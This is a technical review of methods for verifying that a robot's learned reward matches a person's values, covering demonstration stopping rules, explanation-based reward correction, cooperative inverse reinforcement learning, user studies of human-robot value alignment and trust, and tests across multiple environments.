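Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in a gridworld, a driving task, the Lunar Lander simulation and Lavaworld, where a robot must reach a goal smoothly without touching lava. Simulated people gave optimal demonstrations from random states. The tolerances for nEVD ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

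Trinh and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other sets aside some demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces all of them. They scored each rule with F1, which equals 1 if the robot never stops too early and never continues after its regret is low enough.

In the gridworld and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule had F1 scores near 1 at every tolerance and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out set. Waiting for the policy to settle took slightly fewer demonstrations in these two tasks, with a median difference of 12%, but was significantly less accurate. A policy can settle because the latest demonstrations all convey the same information, as they would on the bottom row of the six-cell grid. In Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, which have continuous states,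 the value-at-risk rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative, and its F1 scores did not differ significantly from those of the held-out set.

Older guarantees require far more data. Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 1.6 million demonstrations for a tolerance of 0.1 in a common set of gridworlds, and about 65,000 even for a tolerance of 0.5.

The rule also tolerated some bad demonstrations. It stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases as long as no more than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and its overall accuracy stayed above 95% up to about 30%. The simulated errors were careless ones, and a person who consistently ignores one feature could do more damage with the same number of mistakes.

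With the improvement criterion, F1 in the gridworld and driving tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.95 as the required improvement rose from 20% to 60%. In the continuous tasks, it stayed at 0.99. Most of the errors came from robots that were already good enough but kept asking for demonstrations.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A robot can save the person's time by choosing where she demonstrates next. Trinh and colleagues used a rule from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019): the robot asks for a demonstration from the state where its regret has the highest value-at-risk. In the two tasks with finitely many states, this reduced the share of states the person had to demonstrate by about 13%, without making the robot's judgement less accurate.

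Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the regret from a state may come from a decision the robot makes later. Suppose a corridor leads by chance to one of two rooms, and the robot's policy is wrong in each room under a different 4% of the posterior. The 95th percentile of the regret is zero from either room but positive from the corridor, because the policy is wrong in one room or the other under a total of 8% of the posterior. A robot following the rule therefore asks what to do in the corridor, where there is nothing to learn.

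The alternative, PAC-EIG, measures the loss from taking a single action and then behaving optimally. For each state and alternative action, it classifies the robot's choice as correct, nearly correct or wrong, and picks the demonstration expected to give the most information about these labels. The goal is a policy whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, which is the same kind of condition as demonstration sufficiency.

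On random 100-cell gridworlds with two starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached this goal for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ within 50 queries and did better than the value-at-risk rule. On 64-cell gridworlds where the robot could start anywhere, the two performed about equally well. Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries for the unweighted version. With 100 states, four actions, a discount of 0.9 and $\beta = 4$, that limit is about 1.5 trillion. The theorem shows that learning will finish if the model of the demonstrator is right, but the limit is too large to help in planning a teaching session.

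Computation also limits these methods, because MCMC scales poorly to rewards with many parameters. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid solving the task for each proposed reward. They learn a distribution over the optimal action values, then recover the rewards with a single subtraction. They applied the method to Lunar Lander, a highway simulation and two Atari games, and report the first Bayesian IRL from raw pixels. The learned distribution is Gaussian, so a computer can draw independent samples from it. But this distribution only approximates the posterior, so the calculation with 59 samples would bound a percentile of the approximation, not of the posterior itself.

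### Eleven people teach a robot

Trinh and colleagues also tested the three stopping rules, with a tolerance of 0.3, on 11 participants. The participants gave demonstrations through an online interface without knowing which rule was in use. They followed a reward function they were shown in the gridworld and designed their own in the driving task. When the robot stopped, participants saw its policy and rated how well it matched their intent on a scale from 1 to 5.

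| | Value-at-risk | Policy settles | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. A rating is also a weaker measure than regret, because a participant judging a learned policy can overlook the same states she forgot to demonstrate.

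With human demonstrators, the value-at-risk rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than it had in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because people chose informative states, whereas the simulated demonstrators chose at random. Of the human demonstrations, 14% were suboptimal in the gridworld and 8% in driving, even though the driving participants had written the reward functions themselves.

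### Asking the robot to explain its reward

The stopping rule measures regret only within the robot's model of its environment, which may not include the situations that matter later. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose training data contain dogs only in the company of people. The driver always stops for them. She might be stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object. If dogs never appear alone in the car's model, uncertainty about what to do for a lone dog adds nothing to the computed regret, so the car can satisfy the stopping rule without having learned whether to stop for one.

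Their method, REVEALE, looks for such errors by asking the robot to explain its rewards. The robot first learns from pairs of trajectories in which the better one is marked, though neither has to be optimal. As in Bayesian IRL, this gives a posterior over reward functions. The tester then picks states from the training data, and for each state the robot gives its reward and a score for each feature's influence on that reward. The tester accepts or rejects each explanation.

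For the car, the tester can ask about a person walking a dog, a situation the data do contain. If the dog gets a low score, the car might not stop for a dog alone. If the tester rejects an explanation, they either supply the correct scores or choose the better of two explanations, one of which comes from another reward function in the posterior. The robot then removes reward functions that conflict with the feedback, or penalises them if the reward is a neural network. The process repeats until the tester accepts every explanation.

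The simplest explanation is the gradient, which measures how much the reward changes when a feature changes slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so accepting an explanation means approving the weights, and one exact correction reveals the whole reward function. Saliency maps, another common kind, show only the size of each feature's influence. With $d$ features, up to $2^d$ combinations of positive and negative weights can remain possible, so a tester could learn that dogs affect the reward without learning whether the car is rewarded for avoiding them.

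Comparing a robot's weights with a person's can give a different result from comparing their behaviour. In the coffee task, the owner's weights are $(10, -5)$. The cautious robot with $(10, -20)$ is exactly aligned, while the robot with $(10, -0.5)$ takes the wrong route. Cosine similarity, which Mahmud and colleagues use to compare explanations of linear rewards, is 0.80 between the owner and the cautious robot and 0.92 between the owner and the misaligned one. A tester who chose by this measure would pick the wrong robot. Comparing weights makes more sense when the goal is to recover the person's weights for use elsewhere, since the cautious robot would take excessively long detours if the table were larger.

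### Five simulated tasks

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five tasks in which the training data leave the reward ambiguous.

| Task | What the training data leave open |
|---|---|
| Water World | Water always lies in the same places, so the penalty could belong to the water or the location |
| Dog Walk | Whether the car should stop for dogs without people |
| Lava Land | Lava never appears in training |
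| AVNav (route planning) | Roads with good mobile reception also tend to have more accidents |
| Coin Rush | Coins and enemies always have the same colours |

For the linear rewards in the first three tasks, the robot had 128 ranked pairs of trajectories and 64 ranked pairs of explanations. For the non-linear rewards in the last two, it had 1,024 trajectory pairs and 256 explanation pairs. Without explanations, accuracy on new situations stopped improving at 128 trajectory pairs for linear rewards and 1,024 for non-linear ones, in experiments with up to 2,048.

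With ranked gradient explanations, the robot's average reward matched the optimum in Water World and Lava Land. In Dog Walk, its average penalty fell from 4.19 without explanations to 2.01 with them, close to the optimum of 2.00. In Coin Rush, its reward rose from zero to 29.11 out of a possible 29.34. In route planning, its average penalty fell from 6.20 to 4.41, still above the optimum of 3.58.

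Saliency maps made the car's performance in Dog Walk much worse, with an average penalty of 15.6. The maps showed that dogs were important but not whether the car should stop for them. Even with gradients or a related method, a car that learned from ranked explanations still entered risky states about 11% of the time, although its average penalty was close to the optimum.

Mahmud and colleagues do not describe any experiment with human testers. They assume that all the feedback is correct and that the tester and the robot compare explanations in the same way. A real tester would have to rank dozens or hundreds of pairs of feature scores, and someone who cannot state her own reward weights may find that harder than choosing between two drives.

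### Explanations that are easier to answer

Other researchers have tried explanations that people may find more natural. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes a method that shows how the reward would have changed if the robot had acted differently. Its evaluation measures how much a model standing in for a human learns from these contrasts. People can also give the robot reasons for their preferences in ordinary language, which *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses to help keep the learned reward from relying on coincidences in the data. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with instructions about what matters, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that use language.

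Merker and colleagues address the case of the inattentive coffee owner. Their method, ASQ, measures how much each feature varies across her demonstrations and compares that with the variation in demonstrations from simulated people who either cared about the feature or ignored it. If the distance to the laptop varies as much as it would for someone ignoring it, the robot tells her it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations with the laptop in mind. When it then learns about each feature, it gives more weight to the demonstrations in which she was attending to that feature. If the distance still varies in the new demonstrations, she probably doesn't care about it.

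In simulation, the robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random requests or additional unguided demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot act or receiving no guidance. The robot can ask only about features on its list of candidates, so a person or a language model must first add the laptop to that list.

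## What happens when humans and robots estimate each other's values during a task?

All the methods so far separate teaching and testing from the work. When a person and a robot share a task, the robot uses the person's actions and answers to infer what she wants, while she forms an impression of what it has learned. Her impression is an informal check on the robot's objective, and often the only check.

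### Teaching as part of the task

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled a shared task as a game. The human and the robot act in the same environment and both receive the reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes her preferences. Only she knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over it and updates this distribution as it observes her. Since the robot's payoff is her actual reward, it gains by learning $\theta$ and she gains by teaching it. The robot does not take over her desires: if she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring her some, not to want coffee itself.

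Ordinary IRL assumes that the person performs the task as well as she can, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that this can be a poor way to teach. In their example, a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

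Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever 51 is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, which holds for $\theta$ between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's conclusion that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 is slightly wrong, but it leads to the right action.

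Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward weights. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. Demonstrations designed to teach also visited other rewarding areas, and the robot's regret was significantly lower. These teaching demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed the human was somewhat inconsistent, because a robot that assumes perfect choices can't distinguish between the many rewards that would produce the same path, and one that assumes random choices learns nothing.

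These simulated humans knew how the robot would learn from them. The theoretical optimum also assumes that the two players agree on their strategies before the human learns $\theta$, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity of solving the game by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. This let them solve larger problems, in which the human taught through her actions and the robot achieved more for her by interpreting those actions as teaching.

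### The Scout Exploration Game

Real people and robots start without an agreed strategy, and the people may not know what the robot has understood so far. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied both problems with a browser game. A participant commands three simulated robot scouts that must find a safe path across a 20-by-20-tile map, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. The contents of a tile stay hidden until a scout comes close enough.

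The scouts also have four goals along the way: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. These compete, since a detour to pick up gold takes time. Each goal's importance is a percentage, and the four percentages add up to 100. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven sets of these percentages, called value functions, and gave each participant one at random. Four have a single dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except collecting resources.

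The participant can see her value function on the screen, but the scouts can't. In each round, every scout proposes a route and she accepts or rejects it. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the terrain allows. After a rejection, it acts on a new plan based on the team's revised estimate of her values, without proposing again. If it proposed again, she could keep rejecting routes until she got the one she wanted, and would in effect be steering the scouts herself.

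The experiment tracks three sets of weights:

| | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The user's true values | The value function that the researchers assigned to her |
| The scouts' estimate of her values | Computed from her acceptances and rejections, starting at 25% for each goal |
| The user's estimate of the scouts' estimate | Sliders that she sets after every second round of proposals |

Suppose her true weight for saving time is 70%, the scouts currently estimate it at 40%, and she thinks their estimate is 60%. She overestimates how much they have learned about her values. Because the scouts plan with their estimate, it also serves as their reward function, so she overestimates how well their reward function matches hers.

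### What an acceptance tells the scouts

The scouts first take her answers at face value. Let $\theta$ be their current estimate of the four weights, and let $d_i$ be the difference that scout $i$'s proposal makes to the four goals, compared with plans that leave it out. The model assumes that she accepts the proposal with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_1\, \theta \cdot d_i}},$$

where $\beta_1$ sets how reliably she accepts good proposals. The scouts then move their estimate in the direction that makes her actual answers more probable. With a learning rate of $\eta$, an acceptance changes $\theta$ by $\eta\beta_1(1-p_i)\,d_i$ and a rejection changes it by $-\eta\beta_1 p_i\,d_i$. Afterwards they adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

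For example, suppose a proposal gains one unit of time and loses one unit of resources, with $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$. All weights start at 25%, so the gain and the loss cancel, and the scouts predict a 50% chance that she will accept. If she accepts, the weight for time rises to 35% and the weight for resources falls to 15%. If she accepts a second proposal of the same kind, the weights move by 9 percentage points instead of 10, because the scouts already considered acceptance more likely.

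The scouts then consider why she gave these answers and not others. Someone who says that she likes warm coffee usually means that she does not like it hot, because otherwise she would have said so. In the same way, a user who wants to teach the scouts would choose the combination of answers that brings their estimate closest to her true weights. If $g(m)$ is the direction of the face-value update after feedback $m$, and $\theta^*$ stands for her true weights, the model gives each possible combination a probability

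$$q(m) \propto \exp\left(-\beta_2\, \lVert \theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^* \rVert^2\right).$$

With three proposals there are eight combinations. The scouts compare the one she sent with the average over all eight, and the complete update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\left(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_{m' \sim q}\left[g(m')\right]\right).$$

In the example with one proposal, setting $\beta_2 = 1$ raises the weight for time to 39% instead of 35% and lowers the weight for resources to 11%. The extra term only makes the change larger when there is a single proposal, but it can also alter the direction of the change when there are several.

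The formula requires $\theta^*$, which the scouts are trying to learn, so they substitute their estimate from the face-value update. The extra term therefore reinforces the result of that update. If the user accepts a proposal by mistake, the scouts move further in the wrong direction than if they had taken her answer literally.

The model also assumes that the user knows the scouts' current estimate and how they will revise it. To help her keep track, the scouts always propose the plan that is best by their current estimate. If they propose walking past every suspicious device, a user who cares about devices can see that they have misunderstood her. The preference-based tests described earlier instead choose questions for the information they yield. Yuan and colleagues rejected this approach because a robot that proposes the things it is least sure about can look unreliable.

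### How much the scouts learned

The experiment compared three ways of presenting the proposals. One group saw only the routes. Another also saw a brief explanation, for instance that a route was in the top 1% for saving time. The third group saw the routes, the brief explanation, and a fuller account of what the proposal would gain and lose and how the scouts' weights were changing. The scouts used the same learning algorithm in all three groups, so any difference in what they learned had to come from the users' feedback.

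Yuan and colleagues analysed 135 of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, with 45 in each group. They measured agreement between two sets of weights with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the goals are in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the scouts' estimate with the true values | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
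| Pairs of goals in the right order, if there are no ties | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Average rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts' estimates improved significantly in every group. They were better with explanations than without, a difference that appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted until the end. Full explanations added about ten minutes to the game but had no significant advantage over brief ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that users may have had no attention left for the additional details. Users may also not need the details to find the best answer when they can only accept or reject three routes.

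Four goals form six pairs. A correlation of 0.5 means that the scouts order 4.5 of the six pairs correctly on average, compared with three by guessing. Without explanations the scouts ordered 3.6 correctly, so explaining the proposals added a little less than one correct pair.

Ties make the figure of 0.5 harder to interpret. If the user values three goals equally and resources at zero, only three of the six pairs of goals have a correct order. An estimate that ranks resources last but gives the other goals slightly different weights has learned nearly everything, yet it scores at most 0.71 on the version of Kendall's correlation that allows for ties. For some of the assigned value functions, 0.5 may be closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

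The correlation also does not measure the size of the weights, which can affect regret more than their order does. Suppose the user's weights for time, devices, tiles and resources are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the scouts' estimates are 30%, 26%, 24% and 20%. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. But a plan that gains one unit of time and loses two units of resources is worth 0.60 to the user and −0.10 by the scouts' estimates, so the scouts would reject it. A high rank correlation does not establish ε-value alignment, and Yuan and colleagues did not report regret.

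### How well the users read the scouts

The other half of the experiment compared the users' slider settings with the scouts' actual estimates. Users who saw only the proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the beginning ($p = 0.78$), while both groups with explanations improved. From the halfway point onwards, users with full explanations were more accurate than those with brief ones, and their accuracy levelled off sooner, at 50% of the game instead of 75%.

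The difference between full and brief explanations is the less certain result. The $p$-values at the three later points in the game were between 0.019 and 0.031, and multiplying each by three to correct for three comparisons would raise them all slightly above 0.05. It would still be surprising if there were no effect, because the full explanations describe the scouts' weights and the sliders ask about those weights.

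A user could also score well without working out what the scouts had learned. If she assumed they had learned her values, she could set the sliders to the weights on her own screen, and her score would then depend only on how close the scouts' estimate was to those weights. The scouts learned more in the groups with explanations, so users who made this assumption would score higher there too. This could account for some of the gap between those groups and the group with proposals only. It cannot easily explain the gap between full and brief explanations, because the scouts learned about equally well in both.

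The distinction matters if the user's impression is to serve as a check. She would compare her estimate of the scouts' weights with her own weights and stop the scouts if the two differed too much. If she assumed that the scouts agreed with her, she would never stop them. Yuan and colleagues recorded the slider settings only for analysis. The settings didn't affect the scouts, and nobody used them to decide whether the scouts were aligned, so the experiment has no false positive or false negative rate. An average correlation doesn't show whether users noticed the particular cases in which the scouts had got their values wrong.

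### What the game leaves open

Each participant had a set of explicit weights on the screen that stayed the same throughout the game, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted. The scouts therefore had to recover a fixed list of numbers from someone who could look it up. The coffee's owner has no such list, and her answers might change as she discovers what she cares about. But assigning the values made it possible to calculate how close the scouts came, which nobody could have done with a participant's own values.

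Yuan and colleagues excluded participants in a way that could exaggerate the results. They removed 19 people for failing attention checks, which is common practice, but they also removed 13 whose alignment scores were unusually low or high at any point in the game. Of those 13, seven had received full explanations, four only proposals and two brief explanations. Removing people for extreme values of the outcome reduces the variation within each group and makes differences between groups look more reliable. The gaps in what the scouts learned would probably remain if the 13 were included, but the smaller difference between full and brief explanations might not.

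Since all three groups had the same scouts, the experiment also cannot separate the effects of the learning rule's two parts. Scouts with the complete rule learned from real people within about 16 rounds of feedback, but measuring how much the assumption about teaching contributes would require a comparison with scouts that take answers at face value. That assumption is least plausible in the proposals-only group, whose users had a poor idea of what the scouts believed and so could hardly choose feedback to correct those beliefs.

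Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated their confidence in the scouts and the likelihood of a harmful outcome. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so users had little reason to distrust them. The researchers left the effect of alignment on task performance for future work.

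### Agreement about what the robot believes

Even if a user knows exactly what a robot believes about her values, the robot is misaligned if that belief is wrong. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, examines this problem in a simulated version of cooperative IRL. Earlier methods usually let the simulated human read the robot's beliefs directly. Here she has only an estimate of them, which she has to update by watching the robot.

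She does this with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at once. Each of the 100 particles is a complete guess about the probability the robot assigns to each possible preference.

1. After each round, she updates every particle as the robot would update its own beliefs after seeing the same actions.
2. She observes the robot's next action and gives more weight to the particles that made this action likely.
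3. She draws a new set of 100 particles in proportion to the weights, so that the good guesses multiply and the bad ones disappear.

The human considers her estimate of what the robot believes when she chooses an action. If she thinks the robot already knows which dish she is cooking, she can pick the ingredient she needs most. If she thinks it is confusing two dishes, an ingredient found only in her dish is a better choice.

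Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with three others in a cooking task and a grid task. One of the three allowed for imperfect human choices but did not model what the human thinks the robot believes, so it is the closest comparison. Over ten runs per setting, the new algorithm gave the robot more confidence in the human's true preference in the cooking task. It also earned the highest average reward in the two larger kitchens (eight recipes with five ingredients, and ten recipes with six).

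The result most relevant to verification comes from varying how consistently the simulated human chose good actions. With a consistency setting of 0.5, she acted almost at random and the beliefs never settled. With settings of 1, 5 and 10, her estimate of the robot's belief matched its actual belief after about 260, 140 and 80 steps, and the final match was about equally close each time. But the robot was less confident in her true preference at 10 than at 5, even though her estimate of its belief became accurate sooner at 10.

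In an extreme case, the robot considers two recipes equally likely and the human knows this. Her estimate of the robot's belief is then perfect, but the robot still does not know which recipe she is cooking. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly consistent human tends to choose actions that are good for the task but less useful for teaching, much like the expert demonstrator in cooperative IRL.

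These experiments used a simulated human instead of real people. It followed the same model of choice that the algorithm assumed, and it tracked 100 hypotheses about the robot's beliefs with a particle filter. Yuan and colleagues' participants could not reliably work out four weights from the scouts' proposals alone, so people may need explanations to track a robot's beliefs as the particle filter does.

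### Measuring what a person knows about a robot's reward

There are other ways besides sliders to find out whether a person has understood a robot. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four measures for linear rewards, meant to show which kinds of explanation work best.

| Measure | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
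| Free response | Describes in her own words what the robot takes into account | Overlap with the robot's features and their order of importance |
| Feature selection | Picks features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and weights them | The same overlap |
| Preferences | Chooses the trajectory that is best by the robot's reward | Share of correct answers |
| Best demonstration | Shows what she thinks the robot would consider optimal | 1 minus the regret, as a share of the best possible reward |

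The overlap is the number of items on both the person's and the robot's lists, divided by the number that appear on either list. Suppose the coffee robot uses two features, delivery and the laptop, and gives delivery more weight. Its list has three items, the two features and the comparison between them. If the owner names delivery, the laptop and speed, in that order, her list has six items, three features and three comparisons. Three of the six are correct, so she scores 0.5, even though her only mistake was to add speed.

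Since all four scores normally lie between 0 and 1, Sanneman and Shah add them up. The sum of free response and feature selection measures knowledge of the reward itself, the sum of the other two measures knowledge of the behaviour it produces, and the total measures both. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether users could predict what the scouts would do. Their sliders resemble feature selection, except that the list contained no irrelevant goals.

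The measures can disagree about the same person. For example, the misaligned coffee robot has weights of 10 for delivery and 0 for the laptop. By its reward, the short route over the laptop is worth 8.1 and the detour 7.29. If the owner believes that the robot has learned to avoid the laptop, she demonstrates the detour and scores $7.29/8.1 = 0.9$ for best demonstration, but she gives the wrong answer to a preference question about which of the two routes the robot would choose. Her demonstration score is high because the detour loses little of the robot's reward, but the route she failed to predict lowers her own reward by 3.69. To find out whether a person would notice a misaligned robot, one should weight each of her errors by how much the behavior she failed to predict lowers her own reward.

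The demonstration score also works only when rewards are positive. On the six-cell grid, the robot with the right weights gets −4.10 for going around the grey cell and −10.81 for cutting across it. A person who wrongly demonstrates cutting across scores 2.64, above the supposed maximum of 1.

Sanneman and Shah planned to test the measures in four settings, from a simple grid to a navigation task that participants would perform while monitoring a second robot. They expected people to learn more from lists of features and weights in simple tasks and more from examples of behaviour in complex ones. The 2021 paper contains the plan but no results.

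### Does alignment improve trust and performance?

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, measured trust and performance in a task where the robot gives advice and the person decides. The participant guides a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town, some of which contain gunmen. At each site, the robot recommends either sending in an armoured vehicle first, which takes about 15 seconds, or entering without it, which reduces health by five points if there is a threat. The robot's reward function and the participant's both weigh health against time. Unlike the scouts' commanders, the participants used their own weights.

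Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot. The non-learner assumed that the participant's weights were the same as its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and used the estimate to predict her trust and choices, but based its advice on its own weights. The adaptive learner based its advice on its estimate of the participant's weights.

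The robots learned by Bayesian IRL, with a model in which a person follows the advice with probability

$$t + (1-t)\,p.$$

Here $t$ is her trust, from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the probability that she would choose the recommended action on her own. As trust grows, her agreement becomes weaker evidence about her values, so the robot gets less evidence about whether it still deserves that trust. Suppose $p$ would be 0.8 if she cared mostly about health and 0.2 if she cared mostly about time. With a trust of 0.3, she follows the advice with probability 0.86 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so following it roughly doubles the odds that she cares mostly about health. With a trust of 0.9, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.92, so following it barely changes the odds. If she ignores the advice, the odds that she cares mostly about time quadruple at any level of trust below 1.

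Bhat and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, with 30 participants, the robots started from an estimate based on earlier participants from the same population. In the other, with 24 participants, they started from an estimate in which all weights were equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed start: average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
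| Informed start: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed start: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed start: average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed start: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Uninformed start: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With an uninformed start, participants trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than the non-learner or the non-adaptive learner, followed its advice more often, and reported a lower workload. The non-adaptive learner gained almost nothing from estimating their values because it did not act on the estimate. With an informed start, adaptation did not improve trust, since the advice suited most participants from the beginning. Participants said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suspect that its small adjustments made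 it harder to predict.

Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. The score combined remaining health and time, weighted by the preference each participant stated before the mission. Participants usually had enough information to decide without the robot, so they made similar choices whatever it recommended. The adaptive learner's recommendations matched those choices, which probably explains why people agreed with it. Frequent agreement in this task therefore shows that the robot has learned to predict the person, not that its advice improves the outcome. All 54 participants were students at one university, and the task had only two goals and two actions.

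*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiment with 24 participants, so it does not replicate the results. It adds a simulation that varies how dangerous the mission is. A mismatch between the human's and the robot's weights greatly reduced the simulated human's trust when each site had a 70% chance of containing a threat, but trust stayed high when the chance was 30%. This fits the finding of no effect on trust in the scout game, where little could go wrong, and an effect in the second town experiment, where 23 of the 40 sites contained a threat. However, the simulation cannot confirm that danger explains the difference, because it assumes a rule for how trust changes.

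An aligned robot can lose trust under the same rule. Suppose the human and the robot both put a weight of 0.9 on health and 0.1 on time. In the simulation, the human loses 10 units of health in an unprotected encounter, and using the vehicle takes 10 units of time, so the weighted losses are 9 and 1. The robot should therefore recommend the vehicle whenever the probability of a threat is above one in nine. At sites where the probability is 30%, the vehicle is the right choice, but seven times out of ten there is no threat and the vehicle only wastes time. The simulated human judges each recommendation by how it turned out, so most of this good advice counts against the robot. Trust in the simulation was generally low when both were extremely cautious, even though their values matched. A tester who passed robots based on trust would reject this one, and at low levels of danger she would accept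 some that did not share her values at all.

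## Does a test passed in one environment hold in others?

Passing an exact test proves that a rational robot is aligned on one map. The proof depends on the routes available on that map, so the robot can still act against human values when someone moves the furniture and changes those routes.

In the coffee task, the owner's weights for delivery and the laptop are $(10, -5)$. A bold robot has weights $(10, -1)$, and a cautious one has $(10, -20)$. Besides the short route and the usual detour, a robot can now take a longer detour that arrives at step 5, or refuse to deliver the coffee.

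| | Owner | Bold robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route over the laptop | 3.60 | 7.20 | −9.90 |
| Usual detour | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Longer detour | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| No delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With every route open, both robots take the usual detour and are exactly aligned. If a stack of books blocks it, the owner wants the longer detour, but the bold robot carries the cup over the laptop, which leaves her 2.30 worse off. If the books block both detours, she would rather risk the laptop than go without coffee, but the cautious robot refuses to deliver, which leaves her 3.60 worse off.

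Opening a route can also expose a bad reward function. When the longer detour is the only way to deliver, every robot with a positive delivery weight passes the test, whatever its laptop weight. If someone then clears the short route, the bold robot takes it.

Asking about more than the best route exposes the cautious robot's mistake. The robot gives the wrong answer when the tester asks it to choose between the short route and no delivery. That question was too strict for the usual table, but the answer correctly predicts what happens when both detours are blocked. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, with unlimited data from one environment, comparisons between all pairs of trajectories leave fewer possible rewards than optimal demonstrations do. The bold robot, however, ranks the short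 route, the usual detour and no delivery exactly as the owner does, so only a table with different routes reveals its mistake.

### Testing for a known list of environments

A tester who knows which environments the robot will work in can compute the aligned reward polytope for each one and require the robot's weights to lie in every polytope. *Value Alignment Verification* suggests using the intersection of these polytopes but leaves studying it to future work. The tester combines the inequalities from all the environments into one list and prunes it as before.

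For a robot with a delivery weight of 10, the three tables give these conditions on the laptop weight:

- With every route open, it must be below −0.9.
- With the usual detour blocked, it must be below −2.44.
- With both detours blocked, it must be above −9.

The first condition is redundant, so a robot passes if its laptop weight is between −9 and −2.44. Each new environment can shrink this range but never empty it, because the owner's weights satisfy every inequality.

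A test may need only some of the environments on a long list, since many of them produce the same inequalities. Larian and colleagues provide some evidence of this from teaching. Their algorithm, HSCOT, extends SCOT to several environments by first picking the environments that together supply all the inequalities, then picking the feedback within them. They tried it on two kinds of grid, with 50 maps of each kind that shared a reward function, and held back ten maps for evaluation. HSCOT used between four and twelve maps on average to cover every inequality on its list, depending on the grid and the type of feedback. The learner then had zero regret on the held-out maps of one kind and almost none on the other. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantially more regret.

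The held-out maps came from the same generator as the training maps, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a building with much longer corridors. This limit matters in the coffee task because a longer detour exposes the bold robot.

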